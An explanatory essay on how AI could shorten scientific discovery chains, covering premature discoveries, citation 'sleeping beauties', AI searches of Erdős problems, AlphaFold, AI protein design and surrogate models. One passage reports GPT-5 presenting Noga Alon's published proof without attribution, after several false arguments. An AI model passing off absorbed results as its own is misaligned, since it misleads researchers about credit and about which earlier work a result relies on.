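In two days, Google's system also reproduced a hypothesis that José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had reached after years of experiments but had not yet published. It concerned pieces of DNA that spread between bacterial species by using tails from different viruses. But *New Scientist* reported that the system's input included a 2023 paper in which the team had already given an important part of the answer. The system may therefore have shortened the wait before the final step, but it relied on the team's years of experiments.

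## Premature discoveries and the delay before science uses them

The next step in a chain of discoveries cannot begin until somebody uses the previous result. The absorption lag is the time between that result's publication and its use by other scientists. Unlike slack, which comes before a discovery, the lag comes after it.

In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent proposed an explanation for some of the longest lags. He called a discovery premature if nobody can connect its implications to accepted knowledge by a series of simple logical steps. He wanted a test that did more than restate that people had ignored the discovery.

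Prematurity in this sense is a gap in the dependency graph. All the discovery's own prerequisites were in place, or nobody could have made it. But later results need both the discovery and something that connects it to the rest of science (an AND dependency). Nobody can reach those results until somebody supplies the connection, however many people have read about the discovery.

### Mendel's peas

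In 1865 Gregor Mendel reported that crossed pea plants pass on traits in regular ratios, which he explained by separate hereditary units. Biologists made almost no use of his work for 35 years. Stent argues that they knew of nothing in the cell that could correspond to Mendel's units, and that his statistical reasoning was foreign to them. By 1900 biologists had seen chromosomes divide under the microscope, and statistics had become common in their field. In *The Long Neglect of Genetic Discoveries and the Criterion of Prematurity*, the geneticist Bentley Glass recalls pointing out in a 1965 lecture that Mendel's contemporaries did not even know that the cell nucleus mattered in heredity.

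Three botanists published results similar to Mendel's in 1900, which suggests that some prerequisite had recently arrived. It was probably not the connection between heredity and chromosomes, because Walter Sutton and Theodor Boveri made that connection in 1902 and 1903, after biologists had already taken up Mendel's work.

A more familiar explanation, which Stent considers inappropriate, is that Mendel's work was overlooked because he was an obscure monk in a remote monastery. In 1979 the historian Robert Olby questioned whether Mendel's contemporaries had overlooked a theory of genes at all, arguing that Mendel was studying how hybrids breed, not looking for a general law of heredity. If he is right, later geneticists read much of that theory into Mendel's paper.

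### Avery and DNA

In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty, of the Rockefeller Institute in New York, identified DNA as the substance that could turn harmless pneumonia bacteria into virulent ones. This implied that genes are made of DNA. But most biologists thought that DNA repeated the same four units over and over and so, like starch, could not carry information.

By 1950 the biochemist Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of DNA's four units differ between species. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that when a virus infects a bacterium, at least 80% of its DNA enters the cell and at least 80% of its protein stays outside. According to Stent, this experiment changed geneticists' minds almost immediately, because they could now see how DNA might carry information. He says they had made little use of Avery's result before then, and cites a 1950 symposium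 on the first 50 years of genetics. Only one of the 20 essayists discussed the result at any length, and he had doubts about it.

*Avery, MacLeod, and McCarty* (Bearn, 1985) says that the neglect of Avery became part of the "lore" of molecular biology. However, *A Speculative History of DNA* (Cobb, 2016) says that scores of researchers soon accepted that genes are made of DNA, and the US National Library of Medicine's *After the Discovery* counts more than 300 citations of the 1944 paper by 1954. The main opponent, Avery's colleague Alfred Mirsky, argued that traces of protein might have survived the purification. This was an objection to the evidence, but traces of protein would have worried people less if they had thought DNA could carry information.

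It is also hard to say when the delay ended. Cobb notes that Hershey and Chase's samples were too contaminated to prove their point, and that Hershey himself argued in 1953 that DNA was probably not the only hereditary material. In 1961, an article in *Nature* still allowed for genes made of protein.

The strongest evidence against Stent's account is that Avery's paper led to the work that connected its finding to accepted knowledge. Chargaff switched his laboratory to DNA after reading the paper, and Hershey did his experiment partly because Avery's results interested him. Scientists were therefore using the discovery between 1944 and 1952, and those eight years were largely the time that the next steps took.

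Another of Avery's findings is a better example of a premature discovery. He found that sugar molecules from bacteria provoke a stronger immune response when attached to a protein. According to the biographical article *Oswald Avery*, other scientists ignored this for 50 years.

### When ignoring a discovery makes sense

*Prematurity in Scientific Discovery* (Hook, 2002) collects essays on why scientists reject some discoveries and later accept them. Its subtitle, *On Resistance and Neglect*, distinguishes two reactions that Stent's term "prematurity" covers. Scientists mostly neglected Mendel's work and resisted Avery's.

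Stent thought that scientists were often right to ignore premature claims. He drew on the experience of the chemist Michael Polanyi, who between 1914 and 1916 published a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces. Polanyi had strong experimental evidence, but his theory seemed to conflict with what physicists had just learned about electrical forces, and leading authorities found it ridiculous. A new theory of the forces between molecules removed the conflict in the 1930s, yet chemists did not rediscover Polanyi's work until the 1950s. Prematurity therefore explains only about the first half of the delay, because after that chemists could have connected his theory to accepted physics but had stopped looking.

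Polanyi nevertheless believed that the rejection was unavoidable. He thought that scientists need a shared picture of nature to work together, and must presume that evidence against it is wrong. Stent gives an example in which this presumption probably saved a great deal of work. In the 1960s some psychologists reported that they could transfer a memory by injecting one animal with an extract from another. Nobody could connect such a result with what they knew about the brain, so few brain researchers tried to check the reports, and the experiments proved hard to repeat.

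If one in 100 such claims is true and each takes a laboratory a year to check, a field needs an average of 100 laboratory-years to find one true claim. Faster tests would weaken Polanyi's argument, which hardly applies to a mathematical proof that a computer can check in minutes.

### Sleeping beauties

Citations offer a way to measure how long scientists take to use a discovery, across all of science. In 2004 Anthony van Raan, who studies citation patterns, named papers that receive few citations for years and then suddenly many "sleeping beauties". He described them by how long the quiet period lasts, how few citations they receive during it and how many they receive in the next four years.

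The rarity of "sleeping beauties", papers that get few or no citations at first and many later, depends on the thresholds used to define them. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, Van Raan (2015) found 989,205 physics papers that nobody had cited in their first five years. Only 52 of them, about one in 19,000, averaged at least five citations a year over the next two. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) also included papers with a few early citations, and put the chance at about one in a thousand.

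To avoid such thresholds, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, proposed the beauty coefficient, *B*. Let *c*ₜ be the number of citations a paper receives *t* years after publication, and let its best year be *t*ₘ, when it receives *c*ₘ citations. Draw a straight line from the citations in the year of publication, *c*₀, up to that peak. Then:

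*B* = the sum, over *t* from 0 to *t*ₘ, of [(*c*ₘ − *c*₀)*t*/*t*ₘ + *c*₀ − *c*ₜ] / max(1, *c*ₜ)

The expression in square brackets is the gap between the line and the actual number of citations. Dividing it by the number of citations gives less weight to years in which people were already citing the paper. The table shows the calculation for an invented record that peaks at ten citations in year 5.

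| Year | Citations | Height of the line | Gap | Gap ÷ max(1, citations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to a *B* of 14. A paper whose citations rose steadily along the line would score zero. Ke and colleagues date the "awakening" to the year when the record is furthest from the line, which here is year 4.

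If nobody cites a paper before its peak, the formula reduces to *B* = *c*ₘ(*t*ₘ − 1)/2. A paper that peaks at 100 citations after 50 years scores 2,450, and so does one that peaks at 490 after 11 years. A high score can therefore mean either a long delay or a very popular paper. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out that anyone who wants a list of sleeping beauties still has to choose a minimum score, so the coefficient does not avoid thresholds entirely.

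Ke and colleagues calculated *B* for 22,379,244 papers across the sciences, and separately for 384,649 physics papers. The scores showed no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Chance did not explain the highest scores. A physics paper from 1951 scored 1,722, but when Ke and colleagues reshuffled the citations at random, no paper scored more than about 30.

Papers usually seem to awaken because people in another field find a use for them. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, about 80% received at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. The anthropologist Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of a small social network had little impact for about 30 years, until physicists who study networks began to test their methods on it. A 1958 method for making graphite oxide awoke in 2007, three years after the isolation of graphene, which chemists can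 make from graphite oxide. In a dependency graph, the later work that used these papers had other prerequisites, which were not yet available when the papers appeared.

But citations are a poor record of use. Citations to Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on the method now called principal component analysis began to rise sharply in 2002, although statisticians had used the method for decades and learned it from textbooks. The coefficient can also miss the cases Stent had in mind. Avery's 1944 paper was cited more than 300 times in its first ten years, so it was not a sleeping beauty. Ke and colleagues also left out papers with no citations, which would include any important result that nobody has yet noticed.

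### Solutions that nobody could find

In mathematics, researchers can look for such results using a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, who posed more than a thousand before he died in 1996. The mathematician Thomas Bloom began compiling the list in 2023 because, as Quanta Magazine reports, he found it hard to keep track of which problems people had solved or forgotten. "Open" on his website means roughly that at least one mathematician has searched for a published solution without finding one.

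In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to search for solutions to every open problem on the list. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that it found published solutions to ten of them. Sellke announced that the ten problems had been "listed as open", but an OpenAI executive then called them "previously unsolved" in a post he later deleted, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

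Christian Pommerenke had solved one of the ten problems in 1961, in a brief comment between two theorems. The main argument was in an earlier paper he wrote in German, and the solution was missed even in the published review of the 1961 paper. The solution to another problem followed from a 1984 paper that proved a more general result in different terms and never mentioned Erdős.

None of these solutions was premature in Stent's sense, because an expert could have connected them to the problem in a few steps. The lag came from the difficulty of searching. It wasted some effort; as a student, for example, Sawhney had spent time on an Erdős problem that somebody had already solved. It is much less clear that the lag delayed any later discovery.

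Two months later Google DeepMind ran its own system on 700 open problems, as Feng, Trinh and colleagues describe in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026). Of 200 candidate solutions that people graded, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Eight of those 13 problems already had published solutions. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems had remained open through "obscurity rather than difficulty". The experts found it harder to tell whether a solution was new than whether it was correct.

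### Papers waiting for readers

More discoveries do not make people absorb each one faster. Suppose other scientists need a year to find, check and learn each result in the 20-link chain before they can build on it. Nobody has to build on the last result, so this adds 19 years to the original 100. Thinking 50 times faster then shortens the chain from 119 years to 60.2, compared with 41.2 if there were no delay. Even if researchers made every discovery instantly, the chain would still take 19 years.

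Publishing more results than a field can check can also lengthen the delay. If a field can check 1,000 papers a year and 1,600 arrive, the backlog grows by 600 a year. After five years it contains 3,000 papers, and a new paper waits three years to be checked. Readers can check the most important papers first, but the importance of premature discoveries is the hardest to see.

Theoretical computer science may be approaching this situation. STOC, one of its leading conferences, received about 800 submissions in each of the last two years and lists 1,665 for 2027. The organisers write in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. They expect that some of these authors could not answer basic questions about their own results.

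Each author may appear on no more than five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. Every paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains it. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

Authors have traditionally been the first people to understand a result, and they pass their understanding on in talks and conversations. If they don't understand it, science begins to absorb the result only when somebody else works through the paper. The editors of the blog Proofs and Prompts, introducing Kretschmer's *On AI Disclosures* (2026), write that papers are becoming easy to produce but remain laborious to referee. Refereeing may become less laborious, however. STOC allows reviewers to use AI, and Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, expects AI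 to make reviewing faster and better.

### If AI does the reading

AI systems may be able to build on a result before people have absorbed it. If they read every paper on the day it appears, the 19 years of absorption in the 20-link chain shrink to 19 days. In formal mathematics, a system can safely use a theorem as soon as a computer has checked the proof, even if no one understands it.

People could then fall far behind. If AI completes a link every week in a theoretical field and people need a year to absorb each result, they would have absorbed only one of the 52 results produced in the first year. They would have less trouble keeping up where experiments are slow. Even with thinking 50 times faster, each link in the 20-link chain takes 2.06 years, which leaves time to study the last result while the next experiment runs.

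The delay before people understand new results would still slow the science itself wherever a person has to approve the next step. For example, a regulator deciding whether to allow a clinical trial needs to understand the results behind it, or at least have good reason to trust them.

AI systems may also reproduce results they have absorbed without identifying the source. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* includes a warning from Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who asked the model a question about error-correcting codes. After several false arguments, it gave an elegant proof of half of the answer, and they worked out the other half themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon had posted the full answer nearly three years earlier, with the same proof GPT-5 had given. When asked again in a new session, a stronger version of the model identified Alon's paper. Feng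 and colleagues call this risk "subconscious plagiarism". Missing attributions also remove arrows from the dependency graph, so people cannot tell which earlier results a new one relies on.

Faster reading helps most with results like Pommerenke's, where someone already knows what question to ask. It would have helped less with Avery's, because an AI trained on the biology of 1943 would have learned from textbooks that DNA was too simple to carry information. Chargaff would still have had to measure the proportions of DNA's four units.

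## AlphaFold and the experimental steps it removed

Scientists can sometimes predict a result rather than measure it as Chargaff did. The best-known example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, the small molecules it is made of. AlphaFold is a bypass, a method that reaches a result without the intermediate steps that were once needed.

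### The old route to a structure

Most known protein structures come from X-ray crystallography, which has six main steps. Biologists first express the protein, usually by putting its gene into bacteria that make it in quantity. They purify it and try many chemical conditions to get it to crystallise. Then they fire X-rays at the crystal and record a diffraction pattern of spots. The detector measures the brightness of each spot but not the phase, which is where the X-ray wave was in its cycle. Calculating the protein's shape requires both, so the fifth step is to solve this "phase problem". Finally, biologists build a model by fitting the protein's chain into the resulting map.

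Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, write that determining a single protein structure can take months to years and cost about $100,000 or more. The median team took 11 months just from collecting the data to depositing the structure in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive.

Most attempts failed along the way. *Structural genomics of infectious disease drug targets* gives figures for a centre in Seattle that had cloned the genes for 4,178 proteins by 2011:

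| Stage reached | Proteins | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Gene cloned | 4,178 | – |
| Soluble protein expressed | 2,376 | 57% |
| Protein purified | 1,483 | 62% |
| Usable crystals | 726 | 49% |
| X-ray structure | 226 | 31% |

Only about 5% had produced an X-ray structure, although work on some of the others was probably still under way. *fDETECT webserver* puts the success rate of crystallography at 2% to 10%, and reports that failed attempts account for over 60% of the cost of determining structures.

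### From related sequences to coordinates

Hill and Stein explain that a protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 possible shapes, so a computer testing 10^13 of them per second would take far longer than the age of the universe to try them all. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, instead gets much of its information from evolution.

Suppose a large amino acid at position 12 in a protein chain touches a small one at position 57. A mutation that makes the first smaller may leave a gap that weakens the protein, unless the second becomes larger. Over millions of years, the two positions tend to change together. Someone who compares the same protein in thousands of species can therefore guess that the positions touch, even though they are 45 places apart in the chain.

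The guess can be wrong, because position 12 may also vary with position 90 simply because both touch position 57. AlphaFold 2 uses a neural network to sort out such cases, in four stages:

1. It searches databases for related sequences and lines them up.
2. The network estimates how each pair of amino acids is arranged, and repeatedly revises the estimates to make them consistent. If A is close to B and B is close to C, for example, A cannot be far from C.
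3. The network turns these estimates into coordinates for the atoms, then runs again with its own result as a starting point.
4. It gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100.

DeepMind trained the network on structures from the Protein Data Bank, adjusting it until its predictions came close to the experimental results. It does not need a similar known structure as a guide to predict a new one. Hill and Stein cite tests in which AlphaFold 2 did nearly as well without such a guide.

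The evidence that AlphaFold worked came from CASP, a competition held every two years since 1994. Entrants predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published, so nobody can fit a method to the answers. The main score runs from 0 to 100, and the assessors had long treated 90 as equivalent to an experimental result. Until 2016 the winners' average rarely exceeded 40. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020.

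DeepMind released a database of 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021 and expanded it to more than 200 million a year later. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Its licence restricts commercial use, but open alternatives now include Boltz-2, Chai-1, OpenFold3 and Protenix v2.

Open models now outperform AlphaFold 3 on at least one task. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) tested how well several models could pick out, from 3,532 designed proteins, the 391 that had bound their targets. On a scale where 1 is perfect, AlphaFold 3 scored 0.55 and the open model ESMFold2-Fast scored 0.62. The comparison slightly favours ESMFold2-Fast, which had five runs per design while AlphaFold 3 had one run with three samples.

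### Fifty years of structures

AlphaFold can predict the structures of new proteins without experiments only because experimenters had already determined the structures of many others. Since the early 1970s, they have deposited about 130,000 unique protein structures in the Protein Data Bank. At $100,000 each, these would have cost $13 billion. AlphaFold 2 was trained only on those available by April 2018, and fewer might have been enough. It also needed databases of protein sequences, which grew to cover hundreds of millions of proteins after DNA sequencing became cheap in the mid-2000s.

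In a dependency graph, a predicted protein structure is deeper than an experimental one. A crystal structure is six steps from the protein's gene. A prediction has a recorded depth of at least eight, because it depends on AlphaFold's trained network, which depends on structures that each took those six steps. Researchers still get the new structure sooner, because other people have already finished the first seven steps.

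Most of the $13 billion paid for work that laboratories could do in parallel, so a field without such an archive might build one much faster than structural biologists did if it could fund enough laboratories at once. But some structures depended on earlier ones. For nearly 90% of the recent X-ray structures that Hill and Stein studied, researchers used an earlier, similar structure to solve the phase problem.

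### Confident predictions that are wrong

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold 2's predictions with crystallographic data in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* to find out how far a prediction can replace an experiment. As a baseline, they also compared pairs of crystal structures of the same protein crystallised in two different ways. The table gives the errors in the position of each amino acid's central carbon atom. For scale, neighbouring atoms are about 1.5 ångströms apart.

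| AlphaFold's confidence | Median error (ångströms) | Share wrong by more than 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Under 70 | 3.5 | 77% |
| Two crystals of the same protein | 0.3 | 5% |

Even where AlphaFold is most confident, its errors are about twice as large as the natural variation between crystals. Where its confidence was at least 70, 7% of the predicted side chains (the groups of atoms that stick out from the protein's backbone) clearly contradicted the experimental data. The share was the same among the amino acids that the original researchers had discussed in their papers, which are often the ones that carry out the protein's function.

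An error of one ångström can mislead a chemist fitting a drug into a pocket lined with side chains, though it hardly matters to a biologist identifying a protein's family. The proteins in the test were also easier to predict than most. AlphaFold's confidence score was above 90 for 86% of their amino acids, compared with 36% across all human proteins. However, many of the remaining regions in human proteins have no fixed shape, so experiments often wouldn't find one either.

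AlphaFold 2 usually predicts a single shape, but many proteins work by moving between several. It also leaves out the drugs, metal ions and chemical conditions that can change a protein's shape, which experimenters can include deliberately. AlphaFold 3 and its successors can include some of these, but even if they show a drug fitting plausibly into a pocket, it may not bind there. Changing one amino acid barely alters the set of related sequences that AlphaFold 2 uses, so it may predict nearly the same shape even if the mutation would make the real protein unfold.

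### The phase problem

A predicted structure can remove a step from an experiment even if it contains errors. Crystallographers can estimate the missing phases from a similar structure, a method called molecular replacement. If no similar structure exists, they usually have to collect extra data, often after adding heavier atoms to the protein.

Terwilliger, Afonine and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction*, tested whether predictions could replace this extra work. They chose 215 structures that other teams had solved with the extra data, all published after AlphaFold's training data ended. They discarded the extra data and started from AlphaFold's predictions. Their automatic procedure succeeded for 187 structures, or 87%.

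Crystallographers soon began using AlphaFold's predictions as starting structures for molecular replacement. Before AlphaFold's release, the share of X-ray structures solved by molecular replacement was about 40 percentage points lower among those with no similar earlier structure than among the rest. Hill and Stein found that this gap fell below 10 points after the release. By early 2024, over half of the molecular replacements for proteins with no similar earlier structure used a starting structure from AlphaFold, among cases where the starting structure was reported.

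This use of AlphaFold leaves the earlier steps in place, and most of the failures happened there. In Seattle, 83% of the proteins never produced a usable crystal, so even if every usable crystal had produced a structure, the success rate would have risen from 5% to 17%.

### What researchers did with the structures

Hill and Stein examined 61,638 experimental structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024 and found no decline in deposits after July 2021. Deposits would have fallen if predictions had replaced experiments. Experimenters also did not noticeably move towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly, though Hill and Stein cite another study that found such a shift within narrow classes of protein. Biologists may still need the experiments for the reasons Terwilliger and colleagues found, or they may simply prefer the work they were trained to do.

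Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found a more favourable result. They traced citations through five million papers, patents and other records, and compared researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 with others in structural biology. The AlphaFold group submitted experimental structures at a 45% to 49% higher rate. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab carried it out and kept control of the methods and the report.

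An increase of that size among so many users should have visibly raised the total, which barely changed. One explanation is that the researchers who adopted AlphaFold were already becoming more productive. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers with similar earlier careers, but matching cannot remove differences that are not in the records. Hill and Stein cite evidence that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold.

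AlphaFold's effect on later research is clearer. When DeepMind released its predictions, only 8% of the roughly 570,000 proteins in an expert-curated database had an experimental structure. Because the predictions added little for these proteins and a great deal for the other 92%, Hill and Stein used the solved proteins as a comparison group. Excluding papers that reported structures, they found that research on the unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on the solved ones, with the increase reaching 35% to 40% by 2024.

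The two groups had followed similar trends before the release, which supports the idea that AlphaFold caused the change. However, only about 2% of the papers in 2024 cited AlphaFold. That is too few to explain the increase unless most users of the predictions did not cite them, which is possible now that anyone can look them up in a database.

The biochemist Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that zebrafish eggs need a surface protein called Bouncer for fertilisation, but not how Bouncer recognises sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no previously known role in reproduction. This led the team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognises Bouncer. The team reached this hypothesis without a protein crystal, but still had to test it in the laboratory. Its experiments confirmed the hypothesis, and it published the results in 2024.

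### The next links in drug development

Most drugs work by binding to a protein, so many people expected the new structures to lead to new drugs. An early step in developing a drug is to test whether small molecules bind to the protein. Hill and Stein found no significant rise by 2024 in published tests of this kind on proteins with newly predicted structures. The estimate is imprecise, and companies keep many of their tests secret.

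A structure alone may not be enough to start a drug project, because researchers also need to know what the protein does and whether it contributes to a disease. A drug therefore needs both the structure and the biology (an AND dependency), and AlphaFold supplied only the structure. Papers linking proteins whose structures were newly predicted to disease have increased, so drug projects may follow.

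Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were twice as likely as others to be cited in clinical articles, but found no such increase when they looked at individual researchers instead of papers. A citation in a clinical article doesn't mean that a drug has reached patients.

It is too early to judge AlphaFold by approved drugs. In 1989, biologists published the structure of the protein that the HIV drug saquinavir targets. American regulators approved the drug six years later, in 1995, after an unusually fast review. At that pace, a drug project that began with an AlphaFold prediction from July 2021 would finish in 2027. At the more usual pace of 10 to 15 years, it would finish between 2031 and 2036.

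### Designing proteins that do not exist

Protein design reverses the problem by starting with a task, such as binding to a particular target, and looking for a protein that can do it. Structure predictors make this much easier because designers can check on a computer whether a proposed sequence is likely to fold and bind before paying a laboratory to make it. Early projects tested 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find a few that worked, as Shanehsazzadeh notes, while recent methods need tens or hundreds.

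In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had run such projects without human help in choosing the designs. Each project took one or two days of computing. Two outside laboratories then made and tested the proteins, and 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound their targets. Claude found binders for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable results. It did this by running specialised open models. Joe Horsman, who writes a newsletter for biologists, argues in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (2026) that Claude's real contribution was to coordinate these models.

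OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, that GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins using only reasoning and general-purpose code. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound to their targets, which were five human proteins.

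The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported a success rate of 19%, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (凤凰网, 2026). The three rates come from different targets and tests, so they are not a reliable way to rank the systems. GPT-6 did better in a second experiment, where it started from proteins that already worked. It rewrote the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound.

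A low success rate adds more expense than delay, because laboratories can test many designs at once. If each design independently had a 10.9% chance of binding, 20 designs would have about a 90% chance of including at least one binder. At 27%, eight would be enough. But some targets are much harder than others, and extra designs may not help with those. After finding a binder, researchers still have to test whether it has a useful effect, first in cells and animals and then in patients.

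### Where else a bypass like this could work

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson conclude that AI can unlock progress when a bottleneck has a clear definition and data already exist. AlphaFold's history suggests a more detailed set of conditions, each of which researchers could check in another field:

| Condition | Protein structure | Check in another field |
|---|---|---|
| The question has a definite answer | Two crystals of the same protein usually give nearly the same structure | Do repeated experiments agree? |
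| Many solved cases are public | Journals have required deposits since the 1990s, and there are about 130,000 unique structures | How many results can anyone download in the same format? |
| Cheap data contain clues to the answer | Related sequences reveal which parts touch | Does accuracy fall when the model has to work without these data? |
| New cases follow the same rules as old ones | Nearly all proteins use the same 20 amino acids | Does the model work on cases unlike its training data? |
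| Somebody can test predictions blind | CASP uses unpublished structures | Can people record predictions before the results exist? |
| Users can spot or tolerate errors | Confidence scores flag many weak predictions, and crystal data can expose others | Are low-confidence predictions wrong more often? |

Predicting whether a drug will help patients meets some of these conditions. The question is reasonably definite, and people can record predictions before a trial ends. But each solved case requires a clinical trial, and nobody has found cheap data that reveal as much about a drug's effect on patients as related sequences do about a protein's shape.

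## Simulations and learned models in place of experiments

Where a field has no large archive of solved cases like the one behind AlphaFold, researchers can make a smaller one. They run a slow simulation or experiment on selected cases and use the results to train a surrogate model, which imitates the simulation or experiment but runs faster. According to *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025), this often reduces the computation needed for simulation by several orders of magnitude. It does not always save as much time, because researchers usually collect the slow results in successive rounds.

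### Building a surrogate model

Researchers begin by running the slow method on a starting set of cases, which they usually spread widely over the possibilities. *ALF* (2026), a description of software for such searches, divides each later round into four steps:

1. Fit the fast model to all the results so far.
2. Use it to score new candidates.
3. Run the slow simulation or experiment on the candidates with the best scores.
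4. Add the results to the data.

*Uncertainty-guided active learning for surrogate prediction of stream-finishing wear fields* (2026) gives a small example. To predict how a stream of abrasive grains wears down a metal part held at different angles, engineers simulated 52 angles and trained a group of neural networks on the results. They then simulated the ten angles where the predictions were most uncertain, retrained the networks, and repeated this until they had simulated 92 angles, about 13% of those possible.

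With enough computers, the 52 starting simulations could run at once, and so could each later group of ten. But the engineers needed the results of each round to choose the next ten, so the 92 simulations took five successive rounds. Simulating all 700 or so angles at once would have taken only one round. The surrogate saved most of the work but lengthened the span, which is worthwhile only for researchers who are short of computers or laboratory equipment.

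The later rounds can take up most of the waiting time. *Prediction targets and surrogate models for active learning of spinel oxygen carriers* (2026) describes a search for metal oxides that store and release oxygen. Each run started with 1,000 compositions and added ten in each of 20 further rounds, so the last 200 results were a sixth of the total but took 20 of the 21 rounds. Adding those 200 in two rounds of 100 would be much quicker, but the researchers would choose most of them with less information.

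### Screening a million candidates

Suppose a million molecules include 1,000 good ones. A model catches 80% of the good ones and wrongly passes 1% of the rest:

| | Good | Not good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model selects | 800 | 9,990 | 10,790 |
| Model rejects | 200 | 989,010 | 989,210 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,790 molecules that the model selects, 7.4% are good, compared with 0.1% of the original million. This is a 74-fold enrichment, but most of the selected molecules are still bad because bad molecules were so much more common to begin with. Catching every good molecule would raise the share of good molecules in the selection only to 9.1%. Passing 0.1% of the bad ones instead of 1% would raise it to 44%.

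A laboratory still has to test the selected molecules. At 1,000 a month, testing the 10,790 would take 11 months, and testing the full million would take 83 years. If the laboratory could test all million at once, it would need one month with or without the model. Screening therefore saves a great deal of time when laboratory capacity is limited, but the last round of tests is still necessary.

### Why the best predictions disappoint

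A surrogate can be accurate on average and still be wrong about the candidates that researchers most want to test. Suppose 10,000 candidates are equally good, and the model's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will be about 3.9 points too high on average. Widening the search to a million candidates increases this error to about 4.9 points.

Errors also tend to grow as candidates become less like the training data, and a search for something better than any known example leads towards such candidates. Researchers find these errors and correct the model in step 3, but each correction requires another round.

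In *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which they could measure the problem. They entered a contest to predict how human cells respond when researchers turn down the activity of individual genes. The official grader accepted only two entries a day, so their AI agents wrote an approximate version and tested 4,550 candidates with it.

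One early entry gained six times as much on the approximate score as on the official one. The agents used the official results to improve their approximation, and its correlation with the official score rose from 0.24 to about 0.8. But however fast they could test candidates on the approximation, they had only 47 official results to learn from in 34 days.

### Weather forecasting

Learned models have been most successful in weather forecasting, where they imitate a simulation that already worked well. ECMWF, a European forecasting centre that serves 35 nations, has used its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) in daily operations since 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). ECMWF launched a second version on 12 May 2026. NOAA, the American weather agency, also runs global AI models.

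One version of AIFS produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather. ECMWF reports that it runs more than ten times faster than the physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy. TechSpot reports that one of NOAA's models produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, using 0.3% of the computing its physics-based counterpart needs. These figures exclude the energy used to train the models.

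Some of the speed comes from a shorter chain of calculations. A physics-based model works out the weather a few minutes ahead, then uses the result to work out the next few minutes. AIFS moves six hours ahead at a time, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 successive steps instead of more than a thousand.

AIFS still depends on physics-based models. ECMWF trained it mainly on ERA5, a reconstruction of several decades of weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Each new forecast also starts from a physics-based estimate of the current weather. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that an upgrade to this estimate made the first version's errors in near-surface temperature up to 20% larger, so ECMWF trained the second version on examples of the new estimates. Pinnington (2026) describes in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct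 Observation Prediction* ECMWF's work on forecasting directly from observations, which would remove the need for a physics-based model in the daily forecast.

Record-breaking weather tests whether a learned model works outside its training data. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) describes conflicting results. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models predicted record heat, cold and wind worse than a physics-based model did, but they tested only models that give a single forecast. A model trained to keep its average error low tends to give moderate forecasts, which miss extremes.

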